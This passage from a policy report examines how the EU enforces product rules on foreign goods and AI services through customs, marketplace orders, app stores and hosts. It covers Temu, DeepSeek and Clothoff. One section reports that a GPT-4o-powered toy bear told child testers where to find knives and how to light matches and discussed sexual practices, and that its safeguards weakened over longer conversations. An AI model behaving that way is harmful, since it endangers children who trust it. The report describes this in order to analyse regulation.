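The chance of a check also depends on where the goods arrive. The best-performing member state found non-compliant products at 384 times the rate of the worst, down from 1,884 times in 2024, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *By 2025, 97 per cent of parcels in the European Union*. The Commission still considers the gap far too wide. Austria's finance ministry says in a press release, *Österreichischer Zoll positives Beispiel für effektive Produktkontrollen* (APA-OTS, 2026), that its customs office leads the EU and refuses one item in 5,146, a rate almost 20 times the EU average. If Austria has the highest rate, a 384-fold gap means that the worst state refuses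 about one item in two million.

Goods that customs has released in one member state can move freely to the other 26. The Commission declined to say which country checked least in 2024, telling The Brussels Times that "all rogue traders would immediately divert their items to the weakest point". Its caution is reasonable, though a large trader can probably use its own returned parcels to work out which country that is.

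### What a closer look found

The ordinary figures don't show how many bad products get through, because customs can't count the ones in shipments it doesn't open. In 2025 the Commission tried to get a better idea by coordinating an operation in which customs and other authorities across the EU focused on a few types of goods bought online from outside the EU.

From April to June, customs authorities checked 20,000 toys and small electronic devices. The European Commission's *Large scale EU customs control action* (2026) reports that more than half broke EU product rules and that laboratories found 84 per cent of the products they tested to be dangerous. The laboratories tested only a selection, so the share among all 20,000 may differ. In Austria, 78 per cent of the toys failed, according to *Europaweite Zoll-Kontrollaktion zu Spielzeugimporten aus Drittstaaten* by BAVG, the country's consumer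 health office.

From October to December the authorities checked another 11,338 items. EU Reporter's *Protein powder, sunglasses, moisturiser* (2026), which reprints the Commission's announcement, gives failure rates of 65 per cent for almost 6,000 cosmetics and 60 per cent for more than 2,000 pieces of protective equipment, such as bike helmets and life vests. The rest were food supplements, most of which also failed. Failures ranged from a missing label or document to a forbidden ingredient. Product checks normally count missing papers as a failure because, although a helmet without them may be sound, nobody can tell by looking at the box.

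The authorities chose types of product that they had reason to worry about rather than drawing random samples, and they made the second round of checks on dedicated days. In both rounds they focused mainly on the four marketplaces that send more than 90 per cent of small parcels, which Agence Europe's *EU market is still facing an upsurge in non-compliant small packages* names as Shein, Temu, AliExpress and Amazon. A high failure rate among the chosen products is therefore weak evidence of how often T-shirts or phone cases would fail.

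Still, the result can illustrate the scale of the problem. If half of the six billion items released in 2025 broke some rule, customs caught about one in 51,000 of them:

(6,000,000,000 × 0.5) ÷ 58,391 ≈ 51,000

The true share of bad items is unknown and could well be much lower than half. If it was one in 20, customs caught about one bad item in 5,000, and if it was one in 100, about one in 1,000. The count of items is also crude, because an item is generally one line on a customs declaration, so one refusal may stop a whole pallet. With these corrections, a foreign seller who ships single parcels would still have almost nothing to fear from a routine check, even in Austria.

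### Fewer parcels and more data

The EU is trying to improve these odds by cutting the number of parcels and giving customs better information about them. Since 1 July 2026 it has charged a customs duty of €3 on goods worth less than €150, which used to enter duty-free. The European Commission's *Ensuring fairness and safety* (2026) explains that the duty applies to each type of product in a parcel, so a buyer of five T-shirts pays it once. The average item costs less than €9, so the duty adds at least a third to its price.

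The effect was large and quick. The number of low-value parcels had halved by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU halves cheap parcel influx in bid to rein in Chinese e-commerce* (2026), and had fallen by 60 per cent over three months by the end of October, according to Euronews' *EU to impose €2 fee on all packages entering the bloc* (2026). A €2 handling fee followed on 1 November. If the fall in parcels lasts and customs makes as many checks as in 2025, it will check about 150 items per million, more than twice the previous rate but still below the 2022 rate.

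Some of the goods from the missing parcels probably still reach the EU in bulk shipments to warehouses, from which sellers post them to buyers. That would help inspectors, because customs makes most of its catches in bulk shipments, which somebody in the EU has to declare.

The larger change is the new customs code, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/2108* (2026), which lawmakers adopted in September. Its recitals list the old system's weaknesses, among them that it protected poorly against risks other than lost revenue and had limited capacity to handle online orders. The code sets up an EU Customs Authority in Lille, which is due to start work in 2027 with about 250 staff. According to the Council of the EU's *Modernising EU customs union*, the authority will identify priority areas for checks and set risk criteria, while national customs services continue their own risk analyses.

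The main tool of the EU's customs overhaul will be a data hub that replaces the separate national IT systems. The hub should open for online trade in July 2028 and for all other trade by 2031, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026). Distance sellers will record their sales in it, so authorities can assess a product's risk before it arrives, as Cyprus Mail's *Finance minister hails landmark deal to modernise European borders* (2026) notes. If an officer in Vienna refuses a charger, the hub could then help colleagues in Liège stop the next one.

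The code also treats online platforms and sellers outside the EU as the importers of what they sell there. They must supply the data, pay the duty, ensure that the goods comply with EU law, and have an establishment or a trusted representative in the EU (The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter customs rules with new fees and oversight* (2026)). The most serious failures can cost a company up to 6 per cent of the value of its previous year's imports (The Brussels Times' *EU targets non-EU platforms with strict customs reforms and penalties overhaul* (2026)). Since four marketplaces send most of the parcels, these obligations and penalties may do more for compliance than extra officers would. But the hub will contain only what sellers enter, so those who misdescribe products now could continue to do so.

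### Goods with AI inside

Articles 25 to 28 formally apply to AI systems too, but they take effect when somebody declares goods for free circulation, and nobody declares a download or a web page to customs. Customs officers' powers therefore depend on whether the AI arrives in physical goods or online.

| Foreign AI | What arrives at the border | What customs can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Talking toy with a chatbot on a remote server | The toy, its microphone and its Wi-Fi chip | New toys, but not the chatbot |
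| Camera that analyses faces on the device | The camera and its software | New cameras, but not later software updates |
| Smart glasses that work with a phone app | The glasses | New glasses, but not the app |
| Factory robot | The robot and its controls | The robot, mostly under machinery law |
| Recruitment tool on a website | Nothing | Nothing |
| Model that users download | Nothing | Nothing |

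Customs thus has no role in most of the cases that worry AI regulators, such as hiring software and companion apps.

Customs officers have difficulty recognising AI in goods, partly because customs declarations don't identify it. Teddy bears share the tariff heading 9503 whether or not they talk, and "plush toy" accurately describes both kinds. The CE marking doesn't help either, because it is the same on a high-risk AI system as on an ordinary toy. An officer who opens the box may find a microphone, a charging port and a card with instructions for parents to install an app. The seller's advertising is probably the best clue, since a company that charges €100 for a teddy bear usually advertises the features that justify the price. But sellers also put "AI" on toys that only play recorded phrases.

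The officer would then have to work out which AI rules apply. The high-risk rules will not cover toys until August 2028. Even then, whether AI in a toy is high-risk will depend on whether it works as a safety component and whether toy law provides for a check by a notified body. A chatbot that tells bedtime stories may well fall outside the high-risk rules.

If a toy's AI is high-risk, the manufacturer's declaration of conformity has to cover the AI Act as well as toy law, and an officer can ask to see it. But only an officer who already suspects high-risk AI would notice that the Act was missing. The EU database of high-risk systems wouldn't help, because it covers the listed uses, such as recruitment, and leaves out AI in products. From August 2030, the new toy regulation will require a digital product passport, which customs systems will check automatically. A line in the passport stating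 whether the toy contains AI would be inexpensive to add, and it would make it easy to find AI toys from honest sellers.

For now, customs officers have more obvious reasons to stop a talking toy than what its chatbot says to children. The toy needs an EU contact, safety warnings and, because it has a radio chip, documents under the rules for radio equipment. A toy from a careless manufacturer will often fail one of these requirements, and customs can then keep it out without anyone checking the chatbot.

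### From Cayla to talking bears

Customs is good at keeping out a product that somebody else has already identified. Germany banned the doll My Friend Cayla in 2017, after it had been on the European market for about two years. The customs officers who cleared the dolls had no realistic chance of noticing the open Bluetooth connection, because nothing on the box revealed it. After the ban their task was simple, because German law prohibited importing such devices as well as selling them, and the doll's name was on the packaging.

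With current toys, customs checks may no longer even identify the unsafe products. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG published tests of Kumma, a teddy bear sold by the Singapore company FoloToy. The bear ran on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Its chatbot explained to testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and it discussed sexual practices in detail. The safeguards of the toys PIRG tested tended to weaken as conversations grew longer, so customs officers who asked only a few questions might have found nothing wrong.

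OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models within days, faster than any border procedure could have worked, and FoloToy suspended sales. About a week later FoloToy began selling the bear again, saying it had strengthened the safeguards. The bear itself could have been the same before and after. A customs officer with a list of banned products would not have known which version of the chatbot a given bear would connect to, and neither would a laboratory that had tested one before the change.

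A case from January 2026 was even harder for customs to catch. Security researchers discovered that anyone with a Google account could read about 50,000 conversations between children and toys made by Bondu, an American start-up. The fault was in a website for parents and staff, so a customs officer would not have found it even by taking a toy apart.

Routine checks are therefore a poor way to police AI toys. Suppose that 100,000 of them arrive in the EU in a year. At the average rates for 2025, customs would check six or seven and refuse one. But the toys would be copies of perhaps a few hundred models, so a market surveillance authority could test one of each. It could buy 200 models at €100 each, for a total of €20,000, talk to them for an afternoon, and examine the apps and accounts that come with them. The staff time would cost far more than the toys, but the project would still be modest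 if several countries shared it.

After testing, the market surveillance authority could give customs officers the names and pictures of the toys that failed and ask them to suspend any that arrive, as Article 26 allows. The new customs authority could make talking toys a priority for checks, and from 2028 the data hub could flag a banned toy before it leaves the seller's warehouse. Sellers could rename a toy, so the market surveillance authority would have to update its list regularly. It would also have to repeat its conversations with the toys that passed.

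The threat of holding hardware at customs can also give an authority some influence over the software. A company that sells smart glasses in Europe earns nothing from a pair that customs holds in Liège, so it has a good reason to fix a built-in assistant that breaks the AI Act, even if it has no office in the EU and has ignored every letter. This doesn't work for a companion app that needs no device of its own, because customs has no shipment to hold.

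## What orders and fines have achieved with online marketplaces

Customs officers see a foreign product only after it has been sold, usually on an online marketplace, and is on its way to the buyer. The marketplace can remove the offer without anyone opening a parcel. Several of the largest marketplaces belong to foreign companies with millions of European customers, so their record is some of the best evidence of how a large foreign online business responds to EU orders.

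### What a marketplace has to do

Article 22 of the General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024 to marketplaces that serve consumers in the EU, wherever the company is based. Each must register in the Safety Gate Portal and name one point of contact for authorities and one for consumers. Its website must let sellers enter the manufacturer's name and address, the responsible person in the EU if the manufacturer is outside the EU, and details that identify the product. It must also warn, and then suspend, sellers who frequently offer illegal products.

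If an authority finds a dangerous product on an online marketplace, it can order the marketplace to remove the offer within two working days. The order can also cover identical offers, provided the marketplace can find them from the order's description without judging each product itself. These rules cover toys too, although toys have their own safety law. An authority that judged a talking bear like Kumma to be dangerous could have it removed from a marketplace within two working days, even if its maker never responded.

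The Digital Services Act also requires marketplaces to collect a trader's identity, contact details and business registration, and make an effort to check them, before letting the trader sell. Very large platforms must also assess the risks their service creates for society, including the spread of illegal goods, and take effective measures against them. The Commission enforces these last two duties and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

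As Ashton notes, the Digital Services Act exempts marketplaces from liability for what others sell on them. A marketplace loses that protection if it knows an offer is illegal and leaves it up, which gives it one reason to comply with an official order.

### Two sweeps

In April and May 2025 national authorities ran a joint check, called a sweep, of how well marketplaces were meeting these duties. EU Reporter's *EU product safety rules*, which reprints the Commission's announcement, gives the number of offers and marketplaces. The authorities held a second sweep in 2026, and The Brussels Times reported its results on 7 September.

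| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Childcare | Childcare and gym |
| Listings checked | Just over 1,700 | Nearly 1,700 |
| Marketplaces | 47 | 35 |
| Marketplaces registered in the Safety Gate Portal | 53 per cent | 91 per cent |
| Marketplaces with a contact point for consumers | 64 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Listings with the manufacturer's details | 52 per cent | At least 58 per cent |
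| Orders sent to marketplaces | 252, including other requests | 560 |

Marketplaces quickly met the duties that only required filling in a form. Within a year, registrations rose from about 25 of the 47 marketplaces inspected to 32 of 35. The change in the sample may explain part of the increase, but the European Commission's *Increased action against dangerous products* (2026) reports more than 1,200 registered marketplaces by the end of 2025, so registration had spread far beyond the companies inspected.

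The listings improved much less. In 2025, 52 per cent named the manufacturer. In 2026, 58 per cent gave the manufacturer, the responsible person and the product's identity, so the share naming the manufacturer rose by at least six points, though the products and marketplaces differed between the two years. About 700 listings were still incomplete.

A marketplace registers once, but sellers have to supply the listing details for every product. This only partly excuses marketplaces for incomplete listings, because a web form can reject an offer that leaves the manufacturer field empty. Checking whether the named company has agreed to be listed is much harder. When authorities wrote to the named businesses in 2023, two thirds didn't confirm the role, and a complete listing in 2026 may be no more reliable.

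The sweeps also provide little evidence about whether products are safe. *Resumen informe UE SWEEP 2025*, a summary on a Spanish government website, describes that year's checks as "pro-forma". Inspectors read the offers, so a dangerous cot would have passed if its offer included a full set of details, unless it was already in Safety Gate.

After the 2025 sweep, the authorities sent marketplaces 252 orders and other requests, and the marketplaces replied to 79 per cent. According to *EU safety sweep* by Spielwarenmesse, the organiser of the Nuremberg toy fair, 62 per cent of the orders went to the very large platforms. Ireland alone sent 72, according to *EU and Irish consumer authorities order the removal* (2025), a press release from its consumer authority, the CCPC. That is 29 per cent of the total, from a country with little more than 1 per cent of the EU's population. This may be partly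 because Temu and Shein run their European businesses from Dublin, but Safety Gate alerts are similarly uneven, with a few active countries submitting most of them.

The authorities sent more than twice as many orders in 2026. The listings had improved a little, so the number of orders probably rose because the authorities were more willing to issue them.

### Four companies with a great many sellers

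Shein, Temu, AliExpress and Amazon together account for more than 90 per cent of the small parcels that enter the EU. In principle this should make enforcement easy, because an authority could affect most of these parcels by changing the behaviour of four companies. The first sweep gives this some support, since 65 per cent of listings on the very large platforms named the manufacturer, 13 percentage points more than in the whole sample.

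The joint customs operation of the same spring offers less evidence of improvement. Officers focused on Amazon, AliExpress, Shein and Temu, and more than half of the goods they picked out broke the rules. By then, Amazon and AliExpress had been under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules for more than a year and a half, but Shein and Temu for only about six to ten months.

Concentrating sales on a few marketplaces gives an authority a company to write to and fine, but it doesn't reduce the number of traders who decide what to sell. Temu said in July that its British marketplace alone had more than 100,000 independent sellers (Soares, 2026, *Black Friday Comes With a Price*). Catalina Goanta, an associate professor at Utrecht University, told Soares that checking so many traders is "a very high compliance burden". Some traders hardly know the rules, and Goanta gave the example of young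 people in the Netherlands who set up drop-shipping businesses, in which the trader takes the order and a supplier posts the goods straight to the buyer.

Traders now also sell through social media, where nobody effectively enforces the duty to trace them, according to the European Parliament's resolution *Product safety and regulatory compliance in e-commerce and non-EU imports*, adopted in July 2025 by 619 votes to 26.

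Pressure on a company like OpenAI ought to achieve more than it has with Temu, because OpenAI makes the service it offers and can change it for all its users. An app store that offers other firms' chatbots is much closer to Temu's position.

### The Temu case

Temu, which belongs to the Chinese group PDD Holdings, started selling in the EU in 2023. In 2024 BEUC complained about it to the Commission, and 17 of BEUC's members and other consumer organisations sent the same complaint to their national authorities. The Commission asked Temu for information in June and October that year and opened formal proceedings on 31 October. The proceedings covered illegal products, possibly addictive design, product recommendations and researchers' access to data.

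The Commission then had an independent testing organisation buy products on Temu anonymously. A very high share of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained too much of some chemical or had parts that could come off and choke a child. Based on this evidence, the Commission announced its first provisional finding against Temu in July 2025 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2025). It fined Temu €200 million on 28 May 2026, 19 months after opening the case.

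The European Commission fined Temu for an inadequate risk assessment. According to *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence from its own site. Temu seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods, and it did not properly examine how its recommendations and paid influencers might help to spread them.

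This breach was comparatively easy to prove, since Temu had to hand over the main piece of evidence and the Commission only had to compare it with the results of the test purchases. The AI Office could work in much the same way. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and if the AI Office's own tests found dangers that a provider had understated in its assessment, it would have some of the evidence for a case.

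The fine was about a fifteenth of the maximum, if the 6 per cent limit applies to the whole group's revenue. PDD's revenue in 2024 was about 394 billion yuan, or roughly €50 billion, so the maximum would have been around €3 billion.

Temu had until 28 August to submit an action plan, and the Commission accepted one on 26 October. EUbusiness' *EU accepts Temu plan on illegal products following €200m fine* (2026) lists the plan's five measures. Temu will analyse the risks of its platform, use reliable metrics to judge whether its countermeasures work, and assess the limits of its content moderation. It will also study whether its recommendations amplify illegal goods and how sellers exploit its features to spread them. It has four months to produce an interim risk assessment for the half-year to 30 November 2026.

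All five measures are forms of analysis, which is unsurprising because the breach was poor analysis. Soares reports that the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, criticised Temu for only partly addressing the problem.

Three weeks later, on 17 November, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* that Temu's actual measures against illegal products were inadequate. This finding is provisional, although some reports called it a finding of breach. Temu can inspect the file and reply, the Commission has to consult the Board, and only a final decision could bring a second fine.

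*Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that, in the Commission's view, Temu asks sellers for test reports on a very small share of products and often doesn't check the reports it gets. It classes toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but doesn't prioritise them in its physical checks. The number of moderators has not kept pace with the number of listings. A seller can commit many serious breaches before Temu suspends any of its stores, and if Temu closes one, the seller can keep selling through the others.

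A Temu spokesperson told Soares that the company "respectfully disagrees" with this. Temu says it has invested heavily in compliance and expects "an amicable resolution".

A parallel case under consumer law has produced more visible changes. In November 2024 the network of national consumer authorities, in an action led by Belgium, Germany and Ireland, objected to many of Temu's sales methods. The network accepted Temu's promises to change on 26 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026). Temu will drop "almost sold out" messages and games such as "spin the wheel" that customers had to play to get into the shop. It will also distinguish real discounts from price comparisons and process refunds within 14 days. It has already put a clear "order and pay" button on its European sites.

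Temu's engineers can change all of these features without asking sellers, and an official can check the result by opening the app. This makes a fake countdown quicker to remove than a faulty product such as a charger. Even so, the changes took two years, which is a long time for an AI provider to keep an unlawful feature running while it negotiates.

### AliExpress and Shein

The Commission opened proceedings against AliExpress, which belongs to the Chinese group Alibaba, in March 2024. In June 2025 it made some of the company's promises binding, including better monitoring for illegal goods that sellers offered through hidden links. On the same day it announced a preliminary finding that AliExpress was not properly applying its own penalties to sellers who repeatedly posted illegal offers. The handling of such sellers is also an issue in Temu's case.

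The pressure on Shein came first from France, where a scandal broke in November 2025 over childlike sex dolls on the site. The government asked a Paris court to suspend Shein for three months. Shein took the dolls down and closed its French site to outside sellers. In December the court refused the suspension as disproportionate, though it required age checks before Shein could sell adult products again. The optimists' argument depends on the threat of losing the European market, but here a court would not carry out that threat, even for three months, against a company that had removed the offending goods.

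The Commission opened a case against Shein early in 2026. In November, the consumer organisation BEUC urged it to finish that case as soon as possible, in *Commission’s findings on Temu is a first step*. BEUC also argued that Shein, AliExpress and Amazon, like Temu, fail to deal properly with illegal products. BEUC is a complainant and campaigns for marketplace liability, so it is hardly neutral, but its members buy and test the goods. In tests in France, Denmark and Germany in 2025, 59 of 81 products from Temu and Shein failed European safety standards.

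### Whether removed goods stay away

The first sweep provides a little evidence on relisting. Inspectors found 16 offers of products that were already in Safety Gate. Ashton reports that in six cases a product reappeared after a very large platform had removed it, but does not give the total number of removals. The relisting rate would be more than a third if the six were among those 16 offers, but about 4 per cent if they were among the roughly 150 removals suggested by the orders to very large platforms.

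In 2025 the Commission's web crawler found over 20,800 offers of products already listed as dangerous, which suggests that such offers are common. Some were probably relistings, and others had probably never been removed. Sellers with several stores can easily relist a product through another one, and an order covering identical offers may miss the same charger under another name and with a new photograph.

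No published figures show whether dangerous goods have become rarer on these platforms. The sweeps check paperwork, customs and the consumer groups choose products they already suspect, and the number of alerts rises when inspectors work harder. The total number of dangerous goods arriving has probably fallen since July 2026, but the most likely cause is the new €3 duty. It cut the number of small parcels by 60 per cent in three months, a larger effect than any order to a marketplace has had.

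It would be possible to find out. Suppose an authority bought 500 items at random from one platform each year, and 60 per cent failed in the first year. The standard error of the difference between two such years is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.031

A fall of more than about six points would then probably not be due to chance. The purchases would cost less than €5,000 at the average price of a small parcel's contents, though the laboratory would charge many times that. The next figures of this kind will probably come from Temu itself, in the interim assessment due by the end of February 2027.

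### The draft European Product Act

The Commission plans to address these problems with the European Product Act, a draft of which leaked in September. According to Tanti's summary, marketplaces would have to verify that a product has a digital passport or another record that identifies its manufacturer. A marketplace notified of an illegal product would have to remove it and keep it from reappearing. If it failed to, it could in some circumstances become legally responsible for the product.

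That would place the cost of relisting on the company best able to prevent it. It may change present law less than the word "liability" suggests, because a marketplace already risks losing its legal protection if it knowingly leaves an illegal offer up. The bigger change is the duty to keep the product off the site afterwards. These changes would matter most when the EU representative named on the label is no help, which BEUC's members often find. BEUC's *EU must step up its efforts* concludes that the idea of a representative "does not work" in practice.

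The draft would also charge importers a market surveillance fee that reflects the cost of checking their goods and is lower for bulk shipments than for single parcels. It would move part of enforcement to the EU level, possibly to a new EU market surveillance authority. France asked for such an authority at a meeting of ministers in December 2025, according to Ashton, and the employers' federation BusinessEurope supports one with a carefully limited mandate.

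The Commission was due to present the Act on 6 October. Soares reported on 25 November that it had been delayed, and by early December there was still no formal proposal. Parliament and governments will then have to negotiate the text, so new duties for marketplaces are probably years away. The Commission had planned to propose replacing the rules before its evaluation of the Market Surveillance Regulation, scheduled for the end of 2026. The delay may let it read the evaluation first.

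Accounts of the draft Product Act concern imported goods and do not mention software or AI. Parts of it could still reach AI systems, because Article 74 of the AI Act applies the Market Surveillance Regulation to them. If the Product Act gives inspectors stronger powers by amending or replacing that regulation, those powers would probably extend to AI unless lawmakers decide otherwise. The fee would not extend to AI services used online, because they are not imported as goods. The duties on marketplaces would cover a talking toy bear sold on Temu. Whether they would also cover a companion chatbot in an app store depends on how the final text defines a product and a marketplace. The duty to check for a product passport was clearly written for physical goods.

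## App stores, hosts and model repositories as points of control

Temu can delete a charger from its site without asking the seller. Whether a company can do the same to a foreign AI service depends on how the service reaches its users. A phone app normally comes through Apple's or Google's store. A website runs on a hosting company's servers, an internet access provider carries it to the user, and a payment firm collects any fees. People who run a model on their own computers usually download its weights from a repository such as Hugging Face. Many of these companies have an office in the EU even when the AI provider has none.

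### Who can give orders to whom

The strongest tool comes from a product law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). Article 14(4)(k) lets a market surveillance authority demand the removal of content about a product from a website or app, or a clear warning to users of the site or app. If nobody complies, the authority can require online service providers to restrict access to the site or app, and can ask third parties to carry this out.

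Lawmakers wrote this clause with web shops in mind. Blocking a shop that sells dangerous chargers leaves the chargers in the warehouse. When a chatbot runs on a website, blocking the site cuts off both the sales channel and the product.

An authority may use the clause only against a serious risk that it has no other effective way to eliminate. A missing representative or registration is easy to prove but is hardly a serious risk on its own. Unless national law goes further, the authority could therefore prohibit a system for such a breach but have no power to make anyone block access to it. Member states also choose whether the authority may act alone, through another public body or only with a court's approval, so the same case could take days in one country and months in another.

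Article 9 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Liability of Providers of Intermediary Services*, covers orders from national courts and authorities to act against specific illegal content. The intermediary must report without undue delay whether and when it acted. The power to give the order has to come from another law, such as the Market Surveillance Regulation. According to a recital in Hannes Snellman's *Liability of providers of intermediary services*, orders should normally go to the company with the technical ability to act against the specific item. An app store can remove one app, but an internet access provider can usually only block a whole site, so it should be the last to receive an order.

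Anyone can use the other route, Article 16, to notify a host of illegal content, as the commentary *Article 16* explains. The host must decide how to respond, but it may refuse to act. If it ignores a notice that makes the illegality clear without detailed legal examination, it risks losing its protection from liability.

Article 30, which requires marketplaces to identify their traders, also covers app stores. The stores must collect details that include an identity document and a payment account. In February 2025 Apple removed apps from its EU store, more than 100,000 by one count, because their developers had not declared whether they were traders.

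| Tool | Who may use it | Whom it binds | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market Surveillance Regulation, Article 14(4)(k) | Market surveillance authorities, and the AI Office for systems it supervises | App stores, hosts, internet access providers | Removal or a warning, then restricted access |
| Digital Services Act, Article 9 | National courts and authorities with a power under another law | All online intermediaries | A report on whether and when they acted |
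| Digital Services Act, Article 16 | Anyone | Hosts, including app stores and repositories | A decision, possibly a refusal |
| Digital Services Act, Article 30 | Applies automatically | App stores and marketplaces, except small ones | The trader's identity |

### DeepSeek in Italy and Germany

The closest precedents for cutting off a foreign AI service come from data protection law. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the two companies behind it what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China, according to the Garante's press release *IA*. A day later the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores (Bernabei and Jones, 2025, *DeepSeek app unavailable in Apple and Google app stores in Italy*).

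On 30 January 2025, DeepSeek replied to the Garante that its companies did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them (Garante, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The same day, the Garante ordered them under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect (Garante, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025). It held that the GDPR applied because DeepSeek offered its service in Italy, and that the uninformative reply breached the duty to cooperate.

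The Garante issued its order only two days after its first letter, but the DeepSeek app had already disappeared from the Italian stores, so the order can't explain its removal. CPO Magazine's *Deepseek Disappears From App Stores in Italy as Data Protection Authority Investigates* suggests that DeepSeek withdrew it voluntarily. The order named only the two Chinese companies, so it placed no duty on Apple, Google or Italian internet providers. Italians who had already installed the app could keep using it, according to La Via Italia, and the app remained available in other EU countries. The Garante does not appear to have lifted the order, and it is unclear whether the app ever returned to the Italian stores.

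Other foreign services came back after making changes. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users after a similar order in 2023 and reopened it about four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check. DeepSeek paused downloads in South Korea in February 2025 after the privacy regulator objected, and resumed them in April with a revised privacy policy. Both companies seem to have negotiated because they were losing new users.

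On 6 May 2025, Meike Kamp, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025), asked DeepSeek to take its apps out of the German stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the conditions for such transfers in Article 46(1) of the GDPR. DeepSeek did none of these. According to Matussek, in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*, Kamp decided against a fine because she could not have enforced it in China. She also could not use the GDPR to order the stores to remove the apps, because its corrective powers apply to companies that process the data in question. On 27 June she therefore sent notices under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act to Apple's and Google's Irish companies, which had to decide whether to remove the apps.

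Nothing changed for German users. According to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*, the app was still available in August and Google said it did not intend to remove it. By the end of the year both companies had refused to do so. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, announced a complaint through the stores' own appeal systems and mentioned out-of-court dispute settlement as a possible next step, though that would not bind the stores either.

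The law professor Theodore Christakis argues in *From Transfers to Takedowns*, a summary published by the Cross-Border Data Forum, that Kamp chose the wrong tool. He says the breach she alleged may not exist, because under the EU data protection authorities' own guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from users in the EU is not making a "transfer". He also objects that a notice pushes Apple and Google into judging a complicated privacy dispute. For companies that refuse to cooperate and have no EU base, he recommends a binding Article 9 order that the stores and the developer can challenge in court.

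His second point seems right, so the Berlin case is weak evidence of how app stores would treat an order. A French case is better evidence. In November 2021 France's consumer authority ordered Apple and Google to remove the app of Wish, an American marketplace, and search engines to stop listing its site, because most of the toys and electrical goods it had tested from Wish broke the rules. They complied. France's Constitutional Council upheld the power in 2022, and Wish returned to the stores in 2023 after making changes. Throughout, customers could still shop on the site by typing in its address. The authority had used a consumer-law power worded much like Article 14(4)(k), so product inspectors have a power over app stores that Kamp lacked.

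### Clothoff

Clothoff turns ordinary photographs into fake nude pictures. The service became notorious in the EU in September 2023, when schoolboys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used such a tool on pictures of more than 20 girls. A Spanish juvenile court sentenced 15 of the boys to probation in 2024. No authority in the EU publicly acted against the service itself until October 2025, when the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered the company behind it, registered in the British Virgin Islands, to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

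The order was again based on Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, took effect immediately and addressed only the company. In January 2026 Clothoff was still online through its website and a Telegram bot, though both large app stores had removed it. It is less clear whether people in Italy could still reach it.

Clothoff was much less vulnerable to regulatory pressure than DeepSeek or OpenAI. The provider of a general chatbot has a reputation and business customers to protect, and it can go back to offering a lawful version. The operator of a service whose whole purpose is unlawful can't fix the service and return, so it has no reason to negotiate.

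### An image generator that nobody can trace

The AI Act's ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material, which has applied since 2 December 2026, gives authorities a more direct legal basis for acting against services like Clothoff. Suppose a woman in Lyon learns in January 2027 that a colleague has used a website to make a fake nude picture of her. The site advertises this use, takes card payments, offers an app and names no company.

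Her most urgent need is to have the picture removed, and the AI Act does not help with that. She can send a notice under Article 16 of the EU's *Digital Services Act* to any platform where it circulates. According to a recital of that regulation, very large platforms, especially pornographic ones, should process such notices rapidly. The AI Act doesn't apply to the colleague either, since the use was private, but French criminal law does.

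She complains to the French market surveillance authority, which has to work out whether the case is its responsibility. The case would go to the AI Office if the site's operator also built the underlying general-purpose model, but the French authority can't easily find that out when it doesn't know who runs the site. Most such services probably run on an image model that somebody else published, so the authority could reasonably assume that this one does too and handle the case itself.

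A violation should be fairly easy to prove. A site that advertises undressing people has the banned purpose unless it works only with their consent. Under the Omnibus recitals, the provider of a system intended for such pictures should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. An official can upload a photograph of a colleague who has agreed to the test, and if the site never asks whether she consented, the authority has evidence of the violation.

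In an urgent case, the authority may skip the usual ten-day hearing and send the provider an order with a short deadline through the contact form on its site. The provider will probably not answer, but its silence helps to show that the authority has no other effective means of removing the risk, which the authority must show before using Article 14(4)(k).

The authority orders Apple and Google to remove the app from their app stores. Both stores already forbid such apps, but the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found dozens there in January 2026. The stores should also hold the developer's identity document and payment details, and a French order under Article 10 of the Digital Services Act can require them to hand these over. This is the authority's best chance of learning who the provider is, but a developer who gave the store false papers will remain unknown. Removing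 the app also leaves the website running.

A hosting company in the EU would probably act on a notice alone, since it can quickly see what the site is for. It may also know who pays for the servers. The Digital Services Act covers foreign hosts only if they offer their services in the EU. If a host falls outside the Act and doesn't reply, the French authority can do little more than ask the authorities in the host's country for help.

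The powers that the AI Act borrows from product law don't extend to payment firms. Article 14(4)(k) lets an authority restrict access to a site but doesn't mention payments. The EU regulation on consumer protection cooperation goes further, letting consumer authorities trace financial flows and have a registry delete a domain name. A site that sells a banned service to consumers probably also breaks EU consumer law, which forbids traders to give the impression that people can legally buy something when they can't. The market surveillance authority would have to pass the case on to consumer authorities or prosecutors.

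Payment firms can also act under their own contracts, and they have sometimes done more than regulators. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub within days of press reports that it hosted abuse videos, and the site removed most of its videos. In 2025 pressure from payment firms led Civitai, a site for sharing image models, to ban models built to imitate real people. An authority can send these firms its published decision, giving them a good reason to drop the customer.

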